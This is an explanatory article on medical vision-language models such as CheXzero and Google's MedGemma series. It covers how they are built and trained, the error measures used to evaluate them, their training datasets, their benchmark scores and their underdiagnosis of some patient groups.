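# Medical vision-language models: design, evaluation and fairness between patient groups

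## What medical vision-language models are and the measures used to judge them

Medical vision-language models are artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn to relate medical images to text from examples such as X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Suppose a hospital takes a chest X-ray of a patient who has fluid between the lung and the chest wall, a condition called pleural effusion. One kind of model takes the X-ray and the phrase "pleural effusion" and returns a score, such as 0.87, for how well the phrase fits the image. Another kind takes the X-ray and an instruction to describe it, and returns a written report describing a small effusion on the left, a heart of normal size and no collapsed lung. Researchers have built similar models for skin photographs, retinal images, pathology slides and CT and MRI scans. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image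 understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists drafting reports, answering questions about an image, retrieving similar cases and sorting patients by urgency among the possible uses.

### Models that match and models that write

A matching model (the literature also uses "contrastive" or "CLIP-type") scores how well an image fits a sentence. Its image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, its text encoder does the same for the sentence, and the score measures how close the two lists are. It writes no text, so to get a diagnosis out of it somebody has to supply the sentences. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, did this for CheXzero, a matching model for chest X-rays, with a pair of prompts for each disease, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". If the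 image scores s₊ with the first prompt and s₋ with the second, the probability of disease is

p = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋))

Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73. Researchers call this zero-shot use, meaning that the model performs a task (here, detecting an effusion) without training on examples labelled for that task. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may do badly when prompted with a disease's usual name if the training reports never mention the disease or describe it without using that name.

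A generative model writes text in response to an image and a prompt. The image encoder passes its numbers to a large language model, which produces the answer piece by piece. These models are attractive mainly because the prompt can ask for a full report, a yes or no, or a choice among listed diagnoses. The main danger is hallucination, meaning a fluent statement about a finding that the image does not contain. Matching models cannot fail in that way, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that they often miss finer links between image and text, such as the link between the phrase "right upper lobe opacity" and the opacity's location in the lung, because the two meet only in the final comparison.

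Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, divide the field the same way. The two families share parts, though. Google's MedGemma generative models, whose weights developers can download, take their image encoder from MedSigLIP, a matching model that Google also offers separately.

Models that interpret medical images also differ in their training. General models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude accept medical images among many other inputs. Medically trained models usually start from a general model and are then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of data. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue for this extra step because general models can lack the understanding needed to interpret medical data reliably.

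Results so far only partly support that. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares a medically trained model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. On MedQA, a set of written medical exam questions, the small model answered 69.1% correctly and Gemini 95.1%. On retinal photographs, the small model scored 76.8% and Gemini 63.4%, but Gemini did better on skin images. Gemini's size probably explains much of its lead on the exam questions. The small model's lead on retinal photographs is harder to explain without its medical training.

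### From CLIP to MedGemma 2

The matching approach became prominent with CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on everyday images with their captions. The medical model ConVIRT had already paired chest X-rays with sentences from their reports in 2020, but it still needed some labelled images before it could classify disease. CheXzero (September 2022) could do so without them. Tiu and colleagues started from CLIP's trained weights and continued training on 377,110 chest X-rays and their reports. On 500 X-rays from a different hospital, CheXzero's average performance over five conditions showed no statistically significant difference from that of three radiologists.

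Generative models followed quickly. LLaVA-Med (2023) connected an image encoder to a large language model and learned to answer questions by training on material based on figures in biomedical articles. In 2024, Google adapted its large Gemini models to medicine as Med-Gemini but did not release the weights. MedGemma came out in 2025, and on 9 July, in *MedGemma*, Golden and Pilgrim (2025) announced further versions that handle both images and text. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists a 4-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model that accept images and text, and a second 27-billion-parameter model that accepts only text.

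MedGemma 1.5, which Google described in an April 2026 report, extended the 4-billion-parameter model to whole CT and MRI volumes and complete pathology slides. It can also mark where a finding lies on an X-ray and compare X-rays taken at different times. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the second generation on 3 December 2026. The larger version has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time, and the smaller one can run offline on a phone, according to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026). Both can call outside tools, for example to search a patient's records. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) gives the small model's MedQA score as 82.3%, up from 69.1% for its predecessor.

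Journal publication lags behind model releases. Sellergren and colleagues' paper on the first MedGemma appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026, six months after the report on version 1.5 and two months before version 2. Readers therefore need to check which version a result concerns.

### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Most measures in this field are calculated from four counts. For example, a model might screen 1,000 patients for a disease that 20 of them have.

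| | Model flags the disease | Model calls the patient healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Patient does not have it | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of sick patients whom the model misses, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 16 sick and 931 healthy patients out of 1,000, or 94.7%.

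That last figure flatters the model. A program that called every patient healthy would reach 98% accuracy and find nobody. The F1 score guards against this by leaving the true negatives out. It combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of flagged patients who really are sick (16 of 65, about 25%), and one can compute it directly from the counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives) = 32 / 85 ≈ 0.38

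The program that calls everybody healthy has an F1 of zero. If 400 of the 1,000 patients had the disease and the model kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, its accuracy would fall to 89% and its F1 would rise to 0.85. Both scores would change only because more patients were sick, while the model would be just as good at telling sick from healthy. An F1 score for a rare disease is therefore not comparable with one for a common disease, and the same caution applies when comparing patient groups in which a disease is more or less common.

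The four counts also depend on a decision threshold, the score above which the model's output is read as "disease". With a lower threshold, the model in the example might catch 19 of the 20 sick patients but wrongly flag 196 healthy ones. Sensitivity would then rise to 95% and the false-positive rate to 20%, while F1 would drop to 0.16. The better threshold depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and researchers use different rules to choose one.

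Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, picked the threshold with the highest F1. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the example, J is 0.75 at both thresholds, so it gives no reason to prefer either, although their F1 scores differ sharply. CheXzero's developers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they needed a labelled validation set to calculate. A "zero-shot" model that gives yes-or-no verdicts has therefore often had its threshold set using labels.

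AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on the proportion of patients who are sick, so it can be high where F1 is low. CheXzero had similar AUROCs for pleural effusion (0.932) and consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (0.892), but its F1 scores were 0.704 and 0.333. The radiologists averaged an F1 of only 0.385 on consolidation, so the model's low score there seems to come mostly from the task and the test set rather than from the model.

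AUROC needs a graded score. A radiologist who answers yes or no gives only one point on the ROC graph, not a curve, and so does a generative model that replies in words. This is one reason to expect different measures for the two families. CheXzero's results are mostly AUROC, while Sellergren and colleagues report MedGemma's image classification results as F1 or accuracy.

Chest X-ray datasets include a label called "no finding", which often causes confusion because "positive" means that the image shows none of the listed diseases. If a model classifies a patient with pleural effusion as healthy, the error is a false negative for "pleural effusion" but a false positive for "no finding". Studies of underdiagnosis use both measures, and a high rate on either means that the model misses disease in a large share of the patients who have it.

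### The datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few public image collections. A study can compare patient groups only if the collection it uses records which group each patient belongs to.

| Dataset | Contents | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays with reports, Boston | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most images |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays, Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
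| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest X-rays, Bethesda, Maryland | Yes | Yes | No |
| PadChest | 160,868 chest X-rays with 174 kinds of finding, Alicante, Spain | Yes | Yes | No |
| VinDr-CXR | Chest X-rays from Hanoi, Vietnam (5,323 in the study by Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| HAM10000 | About 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions, Austria and Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| PAD-UFES-20 | About 2,300 smartphone photographs of skin lesions, Brazil | Yes | Yes | No, but skin type for many patients |

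The data on race in these chest X-ray collections therefore comes from two American hospitals, and it is incomplete. The hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR collected race and insurance type only for patients who went into intensive care, so roughly 100,000 X-rays have neither. For CheXpert, the 2021 study had only sex and age, whereas Yang and colleagues also had race. They report that Black patients account for about 16% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 5% of the CheXpert images. When a study splits such a group further by sex, age and disease, it can have very few sick patients from whom to estimate an error rate.

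### Why the performance of subgroups became a concern

Until about 2021, developers of medical image classifiers normally published one performance figure for all patients together. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead compared errors between patient groups. They trained a standard image classifier (one that uses no text) separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and all three combined (707,626 images). They applied the same threshold to every patient and measured how often the classifier gave sick patients in each group the label "no finding". They chose this error because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who may correct the mistake, while a patient whom a screening system wrongly labels healthy may wait longer for treatment or get none.

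In MIMIC-CXR, the classifier's underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, with Hispanic women, for example, underdiagnosed more often than white women. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms about these groups, whereas one that was simply less reliable for them would have raised more. This tendency to err towards "healthy" is the study's strongest evidence that the problem was something other than noise.

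The NIH data were an exception to this pattern, with the highest rates in men and patients over 80. However, the over-80 estimate rested on 37 test images with the relevant label, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying. The choice of measure also affected which groups the classifier appeared to favour. It underdiagnosed women and the young, but among patients it called healthy, the share who were in fact sick tended to be lower for women than for men and lower for the young than for the old, largely because fewer women and young patients were sick.

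The 2021 classifiers learned from disease labels, which software had mostly extracted from radiologists' reports and which may have carried bias. CheXzero was trained without such labels, but Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that it also underdiagnosed women, Black patients and younger adults. Its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists reading the same images.

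## How the models are built and trained

CheXzero learned without disease labels, so any ability it has to identify "pleural effusion" comes from learning which text goes with which image. Google trained MedSigLIP in much the same way, and MedGemma's answers depend on the resulting image encoder.

### How a matching model learns

The image encoder in a recent matching model is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then repeatedly updates every vector using the others, so that the vector for the base of a lung also reflects what lies around it, and condenses them into one vector for the whole image. The text encoder does the same with pieces of words. The model scales both final vectors to a length of 1, so that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity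 between −1 and 1.

Training proceeds in batches of N images with their N reports. The computer calculates the similarity of every image to every report, which gives N² combinations, of which only N are true pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs relative to the rest. Write xᵢ for the vector of image i, yⱼ for the vector of report j and t for a positive scaling factor that the model also learns. CLIP's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

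L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right report for an image out of all N reports, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for a report. Suppose a batch holds three X-rays and their reports, and the first X-ray has a scaled similarity of 4 to its own report and 2 and 1 to the others. The first fraction is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹), or 0.84. If further training lowers the similarity of 2 to 0, the fraction rises to 0.94, even though the X-ray's similarity to its own report is still 4.

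SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, asks a separate yes-or-no question about each combination:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other combination, and b is a learned offset. With the same three similarities and b = −3, the model gives the first report a 73% probability of belonging to the X-ray, the second 27% and the third 12%. These add up to 112%, but they don't need to add up to 100% because the model judges each pair separately. The offset starts out strongly negative because almost every combination is false (999,000 of the million in a batch of 1,000 pairs). The main advantage over CLIP's loss is that no term needs a sum over the whole batch, so the calculation is easier to spread over many chips, and smaller batches work well.

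Both losses treat every report in a batch except the patient's own as a wrong match for that patient's X-ray. This is a bigger problem in medicine than on the web, because many radiology reports describe a normal chest in nearly the same words. If a batch includes two healthy patients, training pushes the first patient's report away from the second patient's X-ray, even though every word of the report may be true of that X-ray. MedCLIP, a 2022 matching model for chest X-rays, replaced the all-or-nothing targets with graded ones that reflect how closely the findings in the image and the text agree.

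### Diagnosis by comparing two sentences

The paired prompts for zero-shot diagnosis can also be full sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Both are needed because a single similarity means little on its own. Suppose X-ray A has similarities of 0.31 and 0.28 to the two sentences, and X-ray B has 0.35 and 0.36. B is closer than A to both sentences, perhaps because of how the hospital took or processed the image, so the first sentence alone would rank B as more likely to show pneumonia. Comparing each image's two similarities ranks A higher, because only A is closer to the first sentence than to the second.

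The formula in the previous section turns the two similarities into a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not the patient's chance of having pneumonia. With the raw similarities, A gets 0.51 and B gets 0.50. If the user multiplies the similarities by a scaling factor of 100, A gets 0.95 and B gets 0.27. Scaling doesn't change the order of the patients, so AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen for one version may not work for the other.

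The wording of the sentences also affects the result. The two sentences differ only in the word "no", and general matching models are known to handle negation badly. Medical training should help, because radiology reports contain a lot of negation ("no pneumothorax", "without effusion"), though few radiologists would write "The patient has no pneumonia". Two studies can use identical weights and still measure different error rates because they chose different sentences. Developers can reduce this dependence on wording by averaging the vectors of several phrasings.

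A hospital with some labelled images can train a small classifier on the image vectors without using any sentences. Google recommends MedSigLIP over MedGemma for this, as well as for zero-shot classification and image search, because none of these tasks requires a written answer.

### An image's path through MedGemma 1

A single vector per image is not enough for a model that has to describe many parts of the picture, so MedGemma passes a series of vectors to its language model. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how the first version does this.

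The software first pads and resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels. A digital chest X-ray often measures about 2,500 by 3,000 pixels, so each new pixel combines roughly eleven original ones. Very fine features, such as the thin line at the edge of a slightly collapsed lung, may be lost.

CT slices need another step. A CT scanner measures density in Hounsfield units, on which air is about −1,000, water 0 and dense bone 1,000 or more. An ordinary colour image has only 256 levels in each of its red, green and blue channels. Radiologists face a similar problem on their screens and solve it with "windows", each of which spreads the available shades over a limited range of densities. Google put a different window into each colour channel:

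| Window | Width and centre (Hounsfield units) | Range covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bone and lung | 2,250, centred on −100 | −1,225 to 1,025 |
| Soft tissue | 350, centred on 40 | −135 to 215 |
| Brain | 80, centred on 40 | 0 to 80 |

Two kinds of brain tissue that are 10 units apart differ by about one level in the widest window and about 32 levels in the narrowest, the brain window. Without the brain window, the encoder would have almost nothing to distinguish them by.

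The image then enters the encoder, which has 400 million parameters and is the same in the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. The encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector per patch, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 vectors. The model averages these in blocks of 16, which leaves 256 vectors, called visual tokens. On a chest X-ray 43 centimetres high, each token covers a square of roughly 2.7 centimetres. A token can still represent a small nodule, since each vector has many entries, but the language model receives only the information that the encoder stores in them.

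A further layer converts the visual tokens into the form that the Gemma 3 language model uses for pieces of words, which are also called tokens. From there on, image and text make up a single sequence, and a prompt can place several images between stretches of text. The model accepts about 128,000 tokens and writes up to 8,192. It produces its answer one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on everything before it:

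P(answer) = Πₖ P(wₖ | visual tokens, prompt, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

This formula also shows how hallucination can arise, since the next word depends on the words already written as well as on the image. After "small left pleural", the word "effusion" is likely regardless of what the X-ray shows, because so many reports contain the full phrase.

The released version of MedSigLIP takes smaller images of 448 by 448 pixels. It has the same weights as MedGemma's encoder, except that Google adjusted the numbers that mark each patch's position. Google found that many medical tasks worked reasonably well at this size, which needs only a quarter of the patches.

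### Four stages of training

The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 went through four stages, while the text-only model with 27 billion parameters went through only the last two.

Google began with the encoder, SigLIP, which had already learned from web images and captions, and trained it further on more than 33 million medical images with matching text. Google gave these pairs a weight of 2% in the training mixture and the original web data the other 98%. The web data helped the encoder keep its earlier skills, which a network tends to lose when it trains on new material alone.

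The language model had been trained on the old encoder's output, so it no longer matched the changed encoder. In the second stage, Google continued Gemma 3's pretraining, with medical images at a weight of 10% and Gemma's original text and images making up the rest. Pretraining means predicting the next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability in the formula above. The developers used visual tokens computed in advance, which saves memory but works only if the encoder stays fixed. They went through the medical material about five times and added no further medical text because the original mixture already contained so much. They then picked the saved version that did best on held-out chest X-ray reports and on image questions in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, without using pathology as a criterion.

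The third stage was distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token of an answer, the teacher supplies a probability q(v) for possible next tokens v, and the student adjusts its own probabilities p(v) to reduce

−Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

If the teacher model gives 70% to "pneumonia", 20% to "oedema" and 10% to "atelectasis", the student model learns that oedema was a reasonable alternative, which it could not learn from the correct answer alone. To save computation, the recipe uses a sample of 256 of the teacher's probabilities per token rather than those for the entire vocabulary of 262,000. In MedGemma 1, this stage used nearly 400,000 text-only medical questions. About half were synthetic, made by giving the teacher five random questions from existing sets and prompting it to write a new one. The student can pick up the teacher's errors and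 biases along with its knowledge.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, used images again. The model writes answers to a question about an image, a rule scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Google found that this generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy reference answers word for word, so it used reinforcement learning for all image training after pretraining.

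To train MedGemma 1.5 on pathology slides, Google rewarded answers by their ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference text. If the reference is "no evidence of carcinoma" and the model writes "evidence of carcinoma", all three of the model's words match, and they cover three of the four reference words, so the answer scores 0.86 out of 1 despite reversing the diagnosis. The reward gives little weight to the word that matters most, although a model trained on many thousands of slides will usually score higher by getting the diagnosis right.

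### What the 33 million pairs contain

The table of training data in the *MedGemma Technical Report* suggests that the medical images are less varied than the figure of 33 million might imply. The shares below are calculated from the table's counts for the encoder stage.

| Material | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology patches | 32,550,599 | 98.1% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 231,483 | 0.70% |
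| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | 199,258 | 0.60% |
| CT and MRI slices | 107,601 | 0.32% |
| Skin images | 53,096 | 0.16% |
| Images from biomedical articles | 41,853 | 0.13% |
| Knee X-rays and other radiology | 1,919 | 0.01% |

About 32.6 million of the pairs are pathology patches, small squares cut from microscope slides. One slide can yield hundreds of patches, so they come from far fewer than 32.6 million patients. If training sampled the medical pairs in proportion to these counts, then with medical pairs weighted at 2% of the training mix, only about one example in 7,000 was a chest X-ray. Developers often sample small collections more heavily than that, so the true share may have been higher.

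All the chest X-rays came from a single hospital in Boston. Google chose CT and MRI slices that a radiologist's report had linked to something abnormal, so normal anatomy is probably rare among them. Google also dropped two public sets of image questions, PathVQA and MedVQA, because of possible quality problems.

A fair comparison between patient groups needs images that the model was not trained on. Google trained MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, which records race, and on PAD-UFES-20, which records skin type. The encoder and pretraining stages used 2,047 of the roughly 2,300 images in PAD-UFES-20, which leaves around 250 for a fair test. Google did not train MedGemma 1 on CheXpert or NIH ChestX-ray14, and it counts both as out-of-distribution data.

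### What MedGemma 1.5 added

MedGemma 1.5 keeps the 4-billion-parameter design of its predecessor. Google froze the image encoder, so all the new abilities had to come from the language model and from the way the software prepares the images. The encoder accepts only two-dimensional colour images, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describes several workarounds for this limit.

Each slice of a CT or MRI volume is entered as a separate 896-by-896 image with 256 tokens, up to a limit of 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens. If a study has more slices, the software picks 85 at equal distances. A chest CT with 300 slices, each a millimetre thick, would lose 215 of them, and a nodule 2 millimetres across could lie between the selected slices. For CT, Google kept the soft-tissue and brain windows and set the widest window to −1,024 to 1,024. MRI has no fixed scale of density, so the software stretches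 each volume between its own darkest and brightest points and copies the result into all three channels.

A pathology slide at full magnification is too large even for this approach. The software finds the areas that contain tissue, picks one of three magnifications at random and cuts the tissue into patches that don't overlap. If there are more than 126 patches, it keeps a random 126 in their original order, which makes 32,256 tokens. At 20×, where a pixel is half a micrometre wide, 126 patches cover about 25 square millimetres, roughly a twelfth of a 15 by 20 millimetre tissue section. At 5×, they could cover the entire section, but with a quarter of the detail in each direction. The patches the model receives can therefore miss a small tumour, and more training would not solve this problem.

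For localisation, the model learned to give the corners of a box around a structure or finding on a chest X-ray. Google trained it on Chest ImaGenome, a set of 39,968 examples that adds boxes and sequences of images to MIMIC-CXR, and used this set only for reinforcement learning. The model also learned from it to compare X-rays taken at different times. During pretraining, Google had removed remarks about change from the X-ray reports. A single image cannot show that "the effusion has grown since yesterday", and a model trained on such phrases learns to make them up.

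The new version's training data also came from more places. Google added 605,732 chest X-rays with reports from a hospital system in India, so images from Boston now make up little more than a quarter of the chest X-rays in the two versions' training data. It also added 282,963 CT studies and 167,674 MRI studies from American outpatient centres, 335,825 whole pathology slides, and skin images from a hospital in Japan and from the public ISIC collection. ISIC's 2018 release overlaps with HAM10000, so HAM10000 may no longer be a clean test for MedGemma 1.5. Google also extended distillation to images, using extra teacher models it had trained specifically on CT, MRI and pathology.

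### What MedGemma 2 changed

MedGemma 2 replaces its predecessor's base model with Gemma 4, which Google describes in its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The two sizes of MedGemma 2 differ in more than their number of parameters.

The larger one, called 26B, is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights. Here, each layer contains many small networks, the "experts", and a selector that sends each token to a few of them. Local Model Watch's *「medgemma-2-26B-A4B-it-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026) lists 30 layers with 128 experts each, of which 8 handle any given token alongside a network that all tokens share. If x is the vector of a token, Eₖ the k-th expert and gₖ the weight that the selector gives it, a layer of this kind computes

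output = S(x) + Σₖ gₖ Eₖ(x), summed over the 8 chosen experts

where S is the shared network. The model thus needs about as much calculation per token as one with 4 billion parameters but can store much more knowledge. It does not save memory, because any expert may be needed next. *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (自由時報, 2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, puts the requirement at about 58 gigabytes, which calls for a data-centre graphics processor.

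The smaller model, E4B, needs about 18 gigabytes in its original form. Compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits, reduces this to 4 to 5 gigabytes and lets the model run on a phone. Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version. Figures for the 26B model suggest that such scores are needed. According to Local Model Watch, a version with standard 4-bit compression had the same most likely next token as the original only 77% of the time on medical questions. The figure was 89% for a compression tuned partly on medical questions and 93% for a milder 8-bit one. These figures don't measure lost accuracy, because a different token is often just a different wording, but they do mean that a hospital running a compressed model cannot assume that the published error rates, for all patients or for any subgroup, still apply.

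The two sizes also have different encoders. In Gemma 4, the image encoder has 550 million parameters in the 26B model and 150 million in E4B. Both accept images that are not square, and the user can set a limit of between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens per image, whereas Gemma 3 always used 256. If MedGemma 2 keeps these settings, it can use more than four times as many tokens to represent a chest X-ray. Of the two Gemma 4 models, only E4B has an audio encoder, so only E4B can transcribe a doctor's recorded dictation.

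自由時報 reports that the training data, which Google licensed or stripped of identifying details, now includes ultrasound, electrocardiograms and surgical videos as well as the types of image used in earlier versions. The article gives no amounts, so it is unclear whether pathology still makes up most of the data. Google has also shifted its emphasis towards records. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) describes a model that Google trained to parse electronic health records and medical literature.

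Tool calling is the largest change in how developers can use the model. Google suggested using earlier versions of MedGemma as one tool within a larger system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro would call the functions. MedGemma 2 can call functions itself. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's kidneys can cope with the contrast dye for a CT scan. The model writes a database query for the patient's latest creatinine value, a blood measure of kidney function. The hospital's software runs the query and adds the result to the model's token sequence. The model then writes a short program to apply the formula for kidney function, a separate secure environment runs it, and the model uses the result in its answer.

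This should prevent many errors of memory and arithmetic, but it also creates new ways patient groups could be treated differently. Until 2021, for instance, the standard American equation for kidney function raised the result for Black patients, and a model trained on older textbooks could still write that version.

### How other developers have built theirs

Unlike MedGemma, which covers many specialties, LLaVA-Rad was built only to write the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities published it in 2025. They first trained a model to match X-rays with their text, using about 697,000 pairs from seven sources. They then connected its image encoder to Vicuna, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained only the small connecting layer to align the two. The team used GPT-4 to clean up the training reports, for example by removing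 comparisons with earlier images, much as Google later did for MedGemma 1.5.

In the last stage, LLaVA-Rad's developers kept the language model's original weights fixed and trained small additions to them. This method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains almost 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 8 numbers wide, they contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors, which a university department can afford. Google offers instructions for adapting MedGemma with the same method, and developers can adjust the language model alone or the encoder as well.

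CheXagent, which a Stanford-led team introduced in January 2024, also deals only with chest X-rays but handles many tasks. The team converted 28 public datasets into a common format of image, instruction and answer, so that one model could learn to name diseases, locate findings, answer questions and write reports. They also trained the language model further on clinical text before connecting it to images. Google did the opposite with MedGemma 1, adding medical text only after image pretraining. No experiment has isolated the effect of when medical text is added, since the two models also differ in their encoders, data and size.

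Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter version, a 2026 design, has no separate image encoder. It cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and feeds each into the language model after a single multiplication. This step uses 35 million parameters in place of an encoder's 550 million. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the model's score on a set of hard medical questions with images as 48.7%, compared with 28.7% for E4B and 58.1% for the 26B model. None of the three had MedGemma's medical training. A separate encoder is evidently not essential for such questions. But without one, developers have no component like MedSigLIP to tune separately on medical images, or to test for differences between patient groups before text is involved.

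Other developers have instead extended what the models can output. HealthGPT (2025), one of the open medical models compared in *Sage-Med* (2026), can produce images as well as interpret them. It can, for example, convert a CT scan into an approximate MRI. It uses separate sets of LoRA additions for interpreting and producing images, because training one language model on both tasks tends to make it worse at each.

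## What the models are tested on and how they score

A generative model answers in words, so evaluators must turn each diagnosis into a question whose answer software can check before they can count the model's errors. Google has done most of this testing for MedGemma itself. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives the scores of the first version, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* compares versions 1 and 1.5 with newer competitors. Each model answered every question once. Google set MedGemma to always pick the most likely next token on the medical tests and left all other models, including its own Gemini and Gemma 3, on their default settings. It also optimised the prompts for MedGemma by hand and found that changing the wording sometimes changed a score considerably, so a lead of one or two points means little.

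### Image classification

Given a chest X-ray, the model has to state whether a particular condition is present, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the label. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, Google tests five conditions: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. On NIH ChestX-ray14, it tests lung opacity, pneumothorax and fracture. Google calculates F1 for each condition and takes the plain average, called macro F1, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one.

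Images from other specialties come with multiple-choice questions. The skin test uses one photograph from each of 1,996 patients. For each photograph, the model chooses among four diagnoses, three of them picked at random from the other conditions in the collection. In the pathology test, it is given a patch of tissue and four to nine options, such as grades of prostate cancer. In the retinal test, it chooses among five grades of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

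The table combines figures from the two Google reports. All are percentages.

| Test | Measure | Gemma 3 4B (base) | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, labels checked by radiologists | Macro F1 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, original labels | Macro F1 | 26.7 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 39.4 |
| CheXpert | Macro F1 | 32.6 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Macro F1 | 32.0 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
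| Skin | Accuracy | 52.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| Pathology patches | Accuracy | 37.1 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Retina | Accuracy | 14.4 | 64.9 | 76.8 | 63.4 |

The first two rows cover the same hospital and the same five conditions, but MedGemma 1 scores 88.9 in the first and 40.5 in the second. For the first, Google left out cases with missing or uncertain labels. For the second, it counted those cases as negative, so an X-ray whose report never mentions the heart became an example of a normal heart. This adds many negatives, some of them wrong, and the lower share of positive cases lowers F1. It is also easier to score well on the first test than it may appear. A program that always answered "yes" would match Gemma 3's 81.2 if 68% of the remaining cases for each condition were positive.

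Medical training raised the base model's score in every row. The gain was largest on retinal photographs, where Gemma 3 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Sellergren and colleagues report a gain of 15.5 to 18.1% on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. These figures are differences in points and match the CheXpert and NIH rows.

A larger language model made little difference to most of these scores, probably because the image encoder stayed the same. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 scored 49.9 on CheXpert, 45.3 on the NIH images and 71.7 on skin images. It was clearly ahead of the small MedGemma 1 only on retinal photographs, where it scored 75.3.

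Large general models have been catching up with MedGemma on medical images. In Google's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.7% on retinal photographs and 42.7% on pathology patches. In the 2026 tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.4% and 59.1%. Google changed some prompts between the tests, but that is unlikely to explain the gain of about 36 points on retinal photographs. The 2026 comparison does not include general models released after April, so MedGemma's remaining leads may have shrunk further.

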